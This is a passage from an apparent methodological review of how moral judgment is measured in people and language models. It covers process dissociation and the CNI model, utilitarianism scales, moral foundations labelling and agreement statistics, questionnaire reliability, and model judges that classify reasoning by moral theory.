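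Their 20 dilemmas are of two kinds. In incongruent dilemmas, harming someone does more good overall, so the norm and the consequences favour different answers. In congruent dilemmas, harming someone does not do more good overall, so both favour refusing. A congruent version of the footbridge case might have a trolley that will only bruise the five workers.

The model assumes that consequences determine the answer with probability U. If they don't, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability D. This gives

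- rejections in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D
- rejections in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose someone rejects harm in 90 percent of congruent dilemmas and 60 percent of incongruent ones. Then U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and D = 0.60 / (1 − 0.30) = 0.86.

A second person might also reject harm in 60 percent of the incongruent dilemmas, but in only 60 percent of the congruent ones. A standard trolley study would treat the two people as equally utilitarian. Process dissociation gives the second person a U of 0, because greater benefits made no difference to their answers, and a D of 0.60.

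There is some evidence that the two scores can move separately. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss the 20 dilemmas with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to argue from either deontological or utilitarian principles. The deontological chatbot raised people's D scores but not their U scores, and the utilitarian one did the reverse. Both effects were still present two weeks later. However, the participants were answering the same dilemmas they had discussed, so they may have remembered particular answers without changing their general outlook.

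### Separating norms from inaction

People who simply dislike acting also score high on D, because following the norm means doing nothing in both kinds of dilemma. The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues developed later, adds dilemmas in which the norm requires action. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

One of its dilemmas concerns a hospital director and a foreign student with a rare virus and a weak immune system. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a drug whose side effects will kill her. In the other two, the director can save her by letting her leave quarantine for treatment at home, which may spread the virus. In one version of each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly, and in the other it causes only stomach cramps. The table shows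 how often two invented people, Tomas and Vera, would act in dilemmas with this structure.

| What acting does | Norm favours | Overall good favours | Tomas | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the student, stops a deadly virus | Not acting | Acting | 40% | 40% |
| Kills the student, stops cramps | Not acting | Not acting | 10% | 10% |
| Saves the student, risks spreading cramps | Acting | Acting | 90% | 40% |
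| Saves the student, risks spreading a deadly virus | Acting | Not acting | 60% | 10% |

Process dissociation uses only the first two rows, which are identical for Tomas and Vera, so both get a U of 0.30 and a D of 0.86. The other two rows show that Tomas is much more willing to act when acting saves the student, while Vera's answers don't depend on the norm.

The CNI model assumes that consequences determine the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms do with probability N, and if neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I. For Tomas, C is 0.30, N is 0.71 and I is 0.50, which means no general preference either way. For Vera, C is 0.30, N is 0 and I is 0.86. Combining the equations of the two models shows that U is the same as C, and that

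D = N + (1 − N) × I

A high D can therefore come from respect for norms, reluctance to act or any mixture of the two.

This has affected published conclusions. *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making* includes a process dissociation analysis in which stress was weakly associated with deontological inclinations (standardized weight 0.13, p = 0.08). In Gawronski and Ng's summary of the CNI results, stress is associated with a preference for inaction, not with sensitivity to norms, which is a different claim from saying that stressed people are more deontological.

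### What C and N measure

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. Scores for sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to moral norms (N) were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 between two tests a month apart. The correlation for general preference for inaction (I) was only 0.41. Outside the dilemmas, people with higher N scores cheated less on a coin-guessing task, whether the money went to them or to charity. C scores did not predict cheating for charity, although a utilitarian might be expected to approve of it.

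Critics object that participants often disagree with the researchers about which norm applies in a dilemma, or about whether the benefits outweigh the costs. Gawronski and Ng reply that the model only describes how answers change when the scenario changes. In their terms, the scores capture judgments that *conform* to a rule, whether or not the person was *following* it. This defence is coherent, but it means that a high N score doesn't show that someone thought about norms. Gawronski and Ng also avoid calling CNI results "deontological", because that word could also describe reluctance to act.

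The reply also doesn't help with a scenario in which changing the norm doesn't change the answers. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* reports that Gawronski and colleagues reanalysed eight of their earlier studies and found that changing the norm had no significant effect in one of the six original scenarios, about an abduction.

Gawronski and Ng say that C fits the central ideas of utilitarianism, but their review found no clear association between C and either half of the Oxford scale. People who scored higher on instrumental harm had lower N and I scores, and people who scored higher on impartial beneficence had lower I scores. One reason may be that the CNI dilemmas mostly ask people to weigh lives against lives, while the beneficence statements mostly ask what people should give up themselves.

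### Language models on the Oxford scale

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models that newer ones have long since replaced. They presented each of the nine statements ten times with each of six versions of the instructions, and let the models reason before answering. Their main conclusion is that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither the public's views nor any established moral theory.

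| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

The conclusion fits the smaller models and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which do split the two parts of utilitarianism, so calling Gemini 1.0 Pro "utilitarian" would be half right. The conclusion doesn't fit the last three models. On beneficence, GPT-4 scored level with the public, the other two scored lower, and all three scored below 4, the neutral point. All three were less utilitarian than the public on harm.

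The paper's significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are, because the 300 responses behind each beneficence average are repeated answers to just five statements. Marraffini and colleagues addressed this by writing 90 more statements with GPT-4's help and having three experts check them. They found similar results on the nine models they tested with the new statements, but none of these were from OpenAI, Anthropic or the Gemini family, so the check doesn't cover the three models that depart from the main conclusion.

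To remove bias, they reversed the scale in half of the prompts and averaged the results, but this can also hide bias. A model that always chose 5 on the numbered scales, whichever end meant "agree", would average 4 and appear stable and neutral. Separate averages for each version of the scale would reveal the problem.

Combining the two parts into one score loses the most useful information. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses the first six statements, three from each part, to compare tests on models conditioned to be utilitarian. On these, a model that fully accepted beneficence and fully rejected harm would average 4, and so would a model with the opposite views.

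### Models in groups

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) used several of these instruments to test how discussing dilemmas with copies of itself changes a model's judgments. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rated how acceptable each sacrifice was, first alone and then in groups of two or three. Discussion made them more accepting of direct, personal harm, but had no significant effect when the harm was impersonal.

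The paper treats the acceptability rating as a "utilitarian score", but in its own sample discussion the ratings change mostly for reasons that have little to do with utilitarianism. In the dilemma, a parent in an occupied country must hand over one child for fatal experiments or lose both. As two copies of a model discuss the case, their ratings rise from 2 and 3 to 5 out of 7. The copies mention minimizing harm, but they also appeal to coercion, parental love and what they call "moral resilience".

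On the Oxford scale, five of the six models accepted instrumental harm significantly more in groups. Keshmirian and colleagues also report a significant overall rise in impartial beneficence, but five of their six estimates for individual models are negative, three of them significantly. Unless the signs in that half of the table are reversed, the groups moved towards only one part of utilitarianism, because they became more willing to harm people but no more impartial, and possibly less so.

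The CNI results have a similar problem. Across all six models, the only significant increase was in approval of actions that both the norm and the consequences favour. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences. But in the CNI model, more approval in that cell can come from a higher C, a higher N or a lower I. Distinguishing these explanations requires all four cells, as the comparison of Tomas and Vera shows. The paper also calls Llama 3.3 "the outcome optimizer", although Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes too.

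### Wording, refusals and the word "no"

Models can give different verdicts when nothing morally relevant has changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

Theory labels are especially unreliable when a model is biased toward answering "no". If a model answers "no" both when asked whether to push the stranger and when asked whether to refrain from pushing, the first answer would count as deontological and the second as utilitarian. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans and found that the models had this bias and preferred inaction more strongly than people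 did. 404 Media reports a yes–no difference of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in four models, and says that companies may introduce the bias when they fine-tune models to be good chatbots.

Neither process dissociation nor the CNI model fully solves this. A model that said "no" to every proposed action would get a U of 0 and a D of 1, which looks like perfect deontology. The CNI model would do better, with a C and N of 0 and an I of 1. But all four versions of the hospital dilemma end by asking whether "you" would act, so "no" always means inaction, and I can't distinguish a reluctance to act from a liking for the word. Researchers can fix this by asking every question in both directions. (*OMIT the Action*, a paper from October 2026, aims at a measure of omission bias that doesn't depend on framing, and applies it to models from several companies.)

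D can also be undefined or unstable when a model answers very consistently. With ten dilemmas of each kind, a model that rejects harm in all the congruent dilemmas and none of the incongruent ones has a U of 1, so D is zero divided by zero. Changing one incongruent answer would make D 1, while changing one congruent answer instead would make it 0. Researchers should publish the raw rejection rates alongside the scores.

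Gawronski and Ng found that people were less sensitive to norms, and more reluctant to act, when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. Researchers who ask a model what it would do, and compare its answers with those of people who were asked what is acceptable, could mistake the effect of the question for a moral difference between the model and people.

Adding a detail to a scenario can reverse a model's preference. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a scenario about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people shifted moderately, but some models reversed their preference completely, which the paper calls "hyper-utilitarian". Some GPT-4 and Claude models also reversed completely when the added detail was someone's "sleepless nights and anxiety",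 which the paper counts as emotional. But anxiety also reduces welfare, so a utilitarian could cite either detail. Alternatively, these models may give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

Finally, researchers have to decide how to count refusals to choose. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them to pick an option. Suppose a model accepts the sacrifice in four of ten dilemmas, rejects it in two and declines to answer the other four. It is 67 percent "utilitarian" if the researcher drops the refusals, 40 percent if refusals count as rejections, and 80 percent if a follow-up prompt turns them all into acceptances. Reporting refusals as a separate category, with the answers before and after the follow-up, would let readers see how much pressing the model for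 an answer affected the label.

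## Labelling text and models by moral foundations

Moral foundations theory is a psychological theory about the concerns people draw on when they judge something right or wrong. Its best-known version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Researchers have labelled tens of thousands of social media posts by foundation, and the labels give a good idea of how well raters agree about the moral content of ordinary writing. Psychologists also measure people's foundations with a questionnaire, which researchers now give to language models.

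### Why a foundation is not a theory

The theory describes what people care about, not which acts are right, and people who share a concern can disagree about why it matters. Each remark in the table advises Nadia to be honest about her brother's bad novel, and a utilitarian could make any of them.

| Foundation | Remark that fits it | Why a utilitarian might say it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | He would be badly hurt by a lie | His hurt lowers total welfare |
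| Fairness | He has always been honest about her work | People do better when they return good treatment |
| Loyalty | Family members don't deceive each other | Families who trust each other are happier |
| Authority | Their mother raised them to tell the truth | Following sensible parents usually turns out well |
| Purity | Flattery would degrade them both | People who feel degraded suffer |

In Dietrich and List's terms, a foundation label records which properties a speaker mentions but not how the speaker weighs them. It is also closer to a norm in Kohlberg's manual (the value at stake) than to an element (the kind of reason that supports that value).

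The word "care" causes the most confusion. The care foundation covers harm to anyone, so GPT-5.5's remark that fewer people die if the trolley is diverted would count as care. Care ethics requires a reason based on a particular relationship or on someone's dependence, and a rater might well label that reason as loyalty. Converting "care" labels into "care ethics" labels would therefore mislabel many utilitarian answers as care ethics and miss some real examples of it. Deontology has no foundation of its own, because a duty can concern any of the five.

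### Agreement in the Twitter and Reddit corpora

In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Thirteen undergraduate research assistants labelled the tweets, with at least three reading each one. The assistants trained in repeated sessions, and early on they discussed disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. They could give a tweet several labels or mark it as nonmoral.

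Each foundation has two labels, one for the virtue and one for the vice, because a tweet about someone getting hurt may not express any wish to look after them. The table summarizes agreement across the seven topics using Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters.

| Label | Lowest kappa | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Harm | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
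| Fairness | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Cheating | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Betrayal | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Authority | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Subversion | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Purity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Degradation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

(The paper also has a column for the whole corpus, but every figure in it is identical to the one for Hurricane Sandy, which looks like a copying error.)

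Only one of the 70 figures behind this table is above 0.60, the one for loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets. The raters' instructions may be part of the reason. Hoover and colleagues asked them to aim for consistency but encouraged them not to take shortcuts that would raise agreement at the expense of their own judgment. This approach makes sense for studying how readers differ. A stricter codebook might have produced higher figures, though perhaps by settling hard cases arbitrarily.

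The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus applies the same approach to longer discussions. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reports that 27 trained annotators labelled 17,886 comments from 12 subreddits on American politics, French politics and everyday life. The corpus splits fairness into equality (equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards in line with merit). It also has a "thin morality" label for comments that are clearly moral but fit no particular foundation. A codebook for normative theories needs a similar label, since "that would be wrong" is a moral claim that fits every theory.

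Even with the labels fixed, researchers can get different data from this corpus depending on how they combine the raters' judgments. The *Mformer* paper counts a foundation as present if at least one annotator marked it, while Hoover and colleagues require at least half the raters. Suppose three raters each mark purity by mistake in 5 percent of comments, independently of each other. About 14 percent of comments would wrongly count as purity under the one-rater rule, and fewer than 1 percent under the half rule. The half rule is weaker when the number of raters is even, because it counts ties as positive. Among the election tweets, most of which had four raters, ties made up 61 percent of the positive labels that came from an even number of raters.

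### Rare labels and hard labels

Hoover and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of moral content and also report PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. For a yes-or-no label, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so its formula leaves out how often raters use the label.

Kappa and PABAK differ most on a set of tweets collected for research on hate speech. Only 6 of its 4,961 tweets count as purity. Kappa for purity is 0.10 and PABAK is 0.98, which corresponds to raw agreement of 99 percent. Nearly all of that agreement is between raters who did not mark a tweet as purity. Together, these values imply that raters marked purity roughly 60 to 105 times, usually on tweets that no other rater marked as purity.

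The authority label in the same tweets shows why it helps to have both measures. Authority is also rare, with 29 tweets, but its kappa is −0.10 and its PABAK only 0.57. Those figures imply that the raters disagreed about authority on around 1,600 tweets. If all the raters had been marking it at random, far more than 29 tweets should have received two marks. Most likely, one or a few raters applied "authority" to something the others didn't. A researcher could check this by rereading the tweets with a single mark, and a clearer definition might fix the problem.

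Rarity can't explain all the low figures. In the #MeToo tweets, degradation was common (941 of 4,891 tweets), yet kappa was 0.28. Subversion was nearly as common and had a kappa of 0.17. Raters sometimes couldn't agree on whether a tweet was moral. About 39 percent of the All Lives Matter tweets counted as nonmoral, but kappa for that label was 0.02. By contrast, the coding guide for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, reports that coders generally agreed on whether moral sentiment was present but were less consistent about which foundation was dominant.

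Raters' own values may affect their labels. Ten of Hoover and colleagues' 13 raters described themselves as at least slightly liberal. On a scale from 0 to 5, the group averaged 3.67 for care but 1.46 for purity. People who rarely think in terms of purity may overlook it in others. Hoover and colleagues published the raters' answers so that other researchers could test ideas like this.

It also matters whether raters describe the writer's view or give their own. In *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), 57 people labelled YouTube comments about celebrities in controversies. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.501 on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity, but only 0.222 on how unacceptable the comment was. A codebook for foundations or theories should have raters identify only what the writer treats as a reason.

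### Five models as raters

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) examined why models judge the same dilemma differently in English and Chinese. It used models instead of student raters to score 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test, all translated so that each existed in both languages. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the stories themselves, not the models' reasoning about them, from −2 to +2 on six dimensions, and Li and colleagues took the median.

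Two of the authors, both bilingual, then scored 40 cases (20 stories in two languages) without seeing the models' scores. Li and colleagues deliberately included many stories on which the models had disagreed or had given different verdicts in the two languages.

| Dimension | Five models, all stories (alpha) | Two people, 40 cases (kappa) | People's mean and models' median, 40 cases (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
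| Care | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Proportionality | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Loyalty | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

(These kappas give partial credit for near misses.)

Li and colleagues call the models' agreement strong because alpha was about 0.63 for all dimensions together and over 95 percent of scores fell within one point of the median. But the scale has only five points, and each model's own score helps determine the median. When alpha is calculated for each dimension separately, only care passes Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions.

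On all six dimensions, the two people agreed with each other more than with the models. Some of this gap comes from picking stories on which the models disagree, which makes the models' median less reliable but doesn't necessarily make the stories harder for people. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary stories, but 40 cases can't show by how much.

The zero for proportionality is partly an effect of skew, since the two people gave nearly every story the same score. But the models' median also differed from the people's mean by 0.61 points on average.

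Agreement with people on purity varied widely between models. Kappa against the people's mean was −0.05 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on which of the two they used, a researcher could conclude that models can't recognize purity or that they recognize it about as well as a second person. The median of all five models reached only 0.24, so combining models isn't necessarily safer than choosing a good one. On one story, the people gave purity −2 and the models' median was +2, the largest gap the scale allows.

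Li and colleagues argue that this variety counts against a bias shared by all five models, since a shared bias should have made them agree with each other and differ from people in the same way. This argument rules out a strong bias common to all five, but a weaker bias, or one shared by three of them, could still move the median.

The study also found that one label can cover two different concerns. Authority in the Reddit stories is mostly about families, while in the Chinese stories it is mostly about institutions. Li and colleagues split the label into family and institutional authority, which slightly improved their predictions of the models' verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged people more leniently when family authority was prominent, while most of the other models judged them more harshly.

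They call the pattern of such effects a model's "moral fingerprint". To find it, they fit a regression that uses a story's foundation scores to predict whether the model condemns the narrator. The regression shows which kinds of story draw harsh verdicts, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned about authority or purity. Unreliable scores also tend to shrink the estimated effects, so a small effect for purity could mean that purity has little influence on the model's verdicts or that the raters couldn't recognize it.

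### Higher agreement on single acts

Agreement can be much higher when the text is simple. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 229 descriptions of a single act, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash still inside. Three people independently chose the main foundation for each act without seeing the original labels, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.895. By comparison, the five models reached at most 0.72 on any dimension, and the highest kappa for the tweets was 0.64.

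The material being labelled explains much of the difference. Ninety-four of the acts came from a set of vignettes that psychologists wrote to illustrate particular foundations. Every description was short and in the same format, and at least one of the three people reported that several foundations fitted equally well for only 15 of the 229. A reasoning trace may discuss several concerns over many paragraphs and reject some of them, so researchers should expect a lower alpha from traces.

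The study also shows that reliable labels can contradict the original ones. The majority choice of the three people matched the original label on 198 acts, or 86.5 percent. The three were unanimous on 202 acts, but on 20 of those they all chose a different foundation from the original. A second round with the same instructions would probably have produced the same 20 conflicts. Either the original labels were wrong or the codebook led the three people to read those acts differently from the original labellers, and only rereading the acts could settle which.

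Zhang and colleagues also rank foundations for each model. They repeatedly asked ten models which of two people was morally better and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Acts labelled authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models. But the averages mix good and bad acts, and a foundation represented by more good acts will have a higher average, so a high rating for authority does not by itself make a model "authority-oriented". The differences are also small. Authority averaged 1019 and care 994, and a 25-point lead means winning about 54 percent of the time.

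### Correcting a model's labels

A rater can also start from a model's suggestion. Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, gave nine people 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. GPT-4o had already assigned each tweet a foundation, identified who was acting and who was affected, and explained its choices. The raters either accepted the labels or replaced them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.979, close to perfect agreement.

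This figure doesn't show that nine people reading the tweets independently would have agreed, because each rater saw the same suggestion and people tend to stay near a proposed answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Two raters who each accepted 95 percent of the suggestions without reading the tweets would still agree at least 90 percent of the time.

Islam and Goldwasser's own comparison points towards anchoring. When raters saw GPT-4o's explanations, their majority judgments made its labels 90.79 percent accurate. Without the explanations, accuracy fell to 64.81 percent. If the labels were the same in both conditions, the labels can't have become worse, so the explanations must have changed what the raters accepted. (The row names in the results table leave open the possibility that GPT-4o produced separate labels without explanations, which would account for some of the drop.)

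The explanations may have helped raters notice something real, but they could also add moral content that a tweet lacked. For example, GPT-4o assigned the authority label to a tweet saying that the Pentagon would require vaccination for all troops, and explained that the Pentagon was ensuring safety protocols. Islam and Goldwasser point out that the tweet only reports a fact and doesn't mention safety protocols.

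They also mention settling three-way disagreements by discussion, which would have raised alpha further if they calculated it afterwards. In a better design, each rater would label the tweet before seeing the model's suggestion, and the researchers would record whether the rater then changed the label. Researchers could also attach convincing explanations to some deliberately wrong labels and count how often raters accept those labels. The same precautions apply when people check a model's theory labels, where an explanation full of philosophical terms could be especially persuasive.

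### Giving the questionnaire to models

Researchers can also give a model the Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead of labelling its text. The questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. For half of them, the respondent rates how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, and for the other half, how far they agree with a moral statement. A newer version, the MFQ-2, has 36 items and divides fairness into equality and proportionality.

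One item on the questionnaire asks respondents whether they agree that it can "never be right to kill a human being". Agreeing raises the care score, but the statement is an absolute prohibition of the kind a strict deontologist would accept. A utilitarian who cared equally about everyone would have to disagree, and so would score lower on care. The care score therefore depends partly on the respondent's moral theory, although it can't be used to identify that theory.

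In an often-cited 2023 study, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the questionnaire to language models and examined how prompts affected the answers. Those models are long out of date, but the question about prompts is still open. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. They then counted how many answers stayed the same.

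Across this questionnaire and two others, on sexism and racism, reliability was acceptable when only the wording or punctuation changed. It fell significantly when the order of the answer options was reversed, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were especially inconsistent. Reversing the options has little effect on people, but a model that tends to pick the first option would switch from one end of the scale to the other without any change in its moral views.

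As with the Defining Issues Test, repeating the same prompt can't detect this. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. So many repetitions give a precise average, but only for one form of the questionnaire.

Instructions to play a character can greatly change a model's foundation profile. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much the scores moved when models adopted different personas. One persona raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the foundations. These three were chosen to illustrate large shifts, so a typical persona has less effect. A foundation profile therefore describes a model under particular instructions. A chatbot's usual instructions may produce a different profile from the bare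 prompt that researchers use.

### Whether the scores measure the same thing in models

In people, the foundations fall into two groups. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports the answers of 1,282 Norwegians. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. Psychologists look for patterns like this as evidence that items meant to measure related concerns go together.

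The same pattern is much harder to look for in models, because measuring correlations between foundations requires a population. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual and leave out factor analysis, a standard method for finding groups of correlated foundations, because nobody knows what a proper sample of models would be. Different models often share training data, so they aren't independent in the way survey respondents are. Giving one model many personas produces a large sample, but the correlations then depend on which personas the researcher chose.

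*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj et al., 2026) compared 50 models on 45 human questionnaires covering personality, values, emotions and other topics. A single dimension explained 47.1 percent of the variation in scores. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about inner experience, while those at the other tended to give socially desirable answers. Two models that scored differently on several questionnaires could therefore differ mainly in how willing they were to describe themselves as having feelings.

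This could affect the MFQ-2, whose answer scale runs from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well". A model trained not to present itself as a person might give low ratings for reasons unrelated to morality. But Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one score before comparing them, so their result can't show whether care and fairness are correlated in models as they are in people. Testing that would require correlations between individual foundations across many models, with the answer options presented in both orders.

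### Whether the scores predict what models write

Jung and colleagues also tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour. They gave the models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager, and asked for advice in free text. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice supported the action associated with each foundation. Advice not to oppose an authority figure, for example, counted as high on authority. None of the three questionnaires, including the one on moral foundations, predicted what the models did in the matching task. (The negative correlations that the paper emphasizes were for sexism and racism.)

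This is good evidence against using the questionnaire to predict a model's advice, but weaker evidence that the questionnaire results are unrelated to the model's concerns. With 17 models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of almost 0.5 in either direction. The scoring is also based on what the advice recommends. A model could take loyalty very seriously, discuss it at length and still recommend reporting the colleague because fairness mattered more in that case. It would then score low on loyalty, just as a follower of Ross can look indifferent to a promise that another duty outweighs.

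Other evidence on consistency is mixed. According to Jung and colleagues, a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's questionnaire answers with their judgments of short moral vignettes and found reasonable validity but low reliability. Both tests used fixed answer options, so even a close match would have been weak evidence about free text. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites work by Simmons showing that models adjust their moral justifications to the political identity in the prompt. Questionnaire scores from a neutral prompt would therefore be a poor guide to those justifications.

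A more direct test would use dilemmas on many topics and have independent raters mark every foundation a model treats as a reason in its free text, whether or not its advice follows that reason. If models with higher loyalty scores also gave loyalty as a reason more often on the same dilemmas, the questionnaire would predict something about their stated reasoning. This result would not show whether they valued loyalty for its own sake or for its effects on welfare.

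## Model judges that sort reasoning traces by theory

Most research groups can't afford to have people mark every reason in thousands of free-text answers, so many use a language model as a judge. The judge reads a reasoning trace, or an explanation that a model wrote after answering, and labels it according to a codebook.

Researchers automated this kind of sorting before chatbots existed. In *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, Ash, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on applied ethics articles by consequentialists and deontologists. It correctly classified over 90 percent of unseen paragraphs. They then ran it on circuit court opinions and concluded that consequentialist reasoning had become more common over time. They labeled each training paragraph by its author's theory, so nobody had to interpret the text. But a consequentialist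 can write a whole page without giving a consequentialist reason, and a classifier can score well by learning which topics and phrases each group tends to use. A language model needs no training articles, only a list of labels and definitions, so whoever writes that list strongly influences the results.

### Sixteen rationales and two theories

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a labelling scheme called MoralLens. In each of the paper's 640 vignettes, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car must kill one of two groups. The groups contain one to five people and differ in age, gender, fitness or social status. The researchers collected 425,600 responses from 85 models. A model that refused or ignored the required format got up to ten attempts in all.

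Samway and colleagues read about 100 responses, drew up a list of 16 rationales, and assigned each one to a theory. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then received only the reasoning and listed the rationales it found there, most relevant first.

| Counts as consequentialist | Counts as deontological |
|---|---|
| Saving the most lives | Treating everyone as morally equal |
| Saving those with longer to live | Choosing at random |
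| Future contribution to society | Saving the more vulnerable |
| Past contribution to society | Saving the underprivileged |
| Number of dependents | Following the law |
| Power to inspire others | Favouring the innocent over wrongdoers |
| Saving the stronger, who are likelier to survive | Protecting animals |
| Saving the weaker, so that everyone might survive | Favouring humans over animals |

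The judge therefore never has to decide whether a response is consequentialist. It picks a rationale, and the researchers' table supplies the theory.

Samway and colleagues score a response by giving the first rationale the judge lists a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. They subtract the deontological share of the total weight from the consequentialist share, which gives a gap between −1 and +1. If the judge lists the consequentialist rationale "most lives" first and the deontological rationale "morally equal" second, the shares are two thirds and one third, and the gap is +0.33. Reversing the order changes the gap to −0.33. The order can therefore change which theory a response seems to favour, but the researchers' comparison with human labels tested only whether the judge found the right rationales.

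### Reasons before and after the decision

Some prompts asked for the reasoning first and others for the decision first. The table shows the average gap across models.

| Difference between the groups | Reasoning before the decision | Reasoning after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| All vignettes | 0.052 | 0.230 |

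If every rationale belongs to one theory or the other, these averages mean that 52.6 percent of the weighted rationales were consequentialist before the decision and 61.5 percent after it. All four rows shift toward consequentialism. The paper's abstract describes reasoning before the decision as tending to favour deontological principles, but the average is slightly consequentialist. That average depends on the mix of vignettes, and without the age dilemmas it would be −0.052, which is slightly deontological.

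The prompts differed in wording as well as order. When asked for a decision first and a "scratchpad" second, models usually wrote the scratchpad first anyway, so Samway and colleagues renamed it "reasoning" in the decision-first version. This change could explain some of the shift. Running the reasoning-first version with the new word would show how much.

The decisions changed too. When the groups differed in size, models scored 0.792 for saving the larger one if they reasoned first and 0.641 if they decided first (1 means always saving the larger group). A model that has just chosen one doctor over five strangers can't defend its choice by the number of lives saved, and may instead cite the doctor's future contribution to society, which also counts as consequentialist. Comparing only responses with the same decision would remove this effect of the decision on the rationale. Reasoning first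 also made the decisions look more utilitarian and the rationales less so, which is a problem for anyone who labels models by their decisions.

In the first of the paper's two smaller comparisons, the model trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist rationales than its closest ordinary counterpart in five of six pairs. In the second, training on human preferences made the rationales more deontological in three of four pairs and less deontological in the pair with the smallest model.

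### How a utilitarian gets a deontological label

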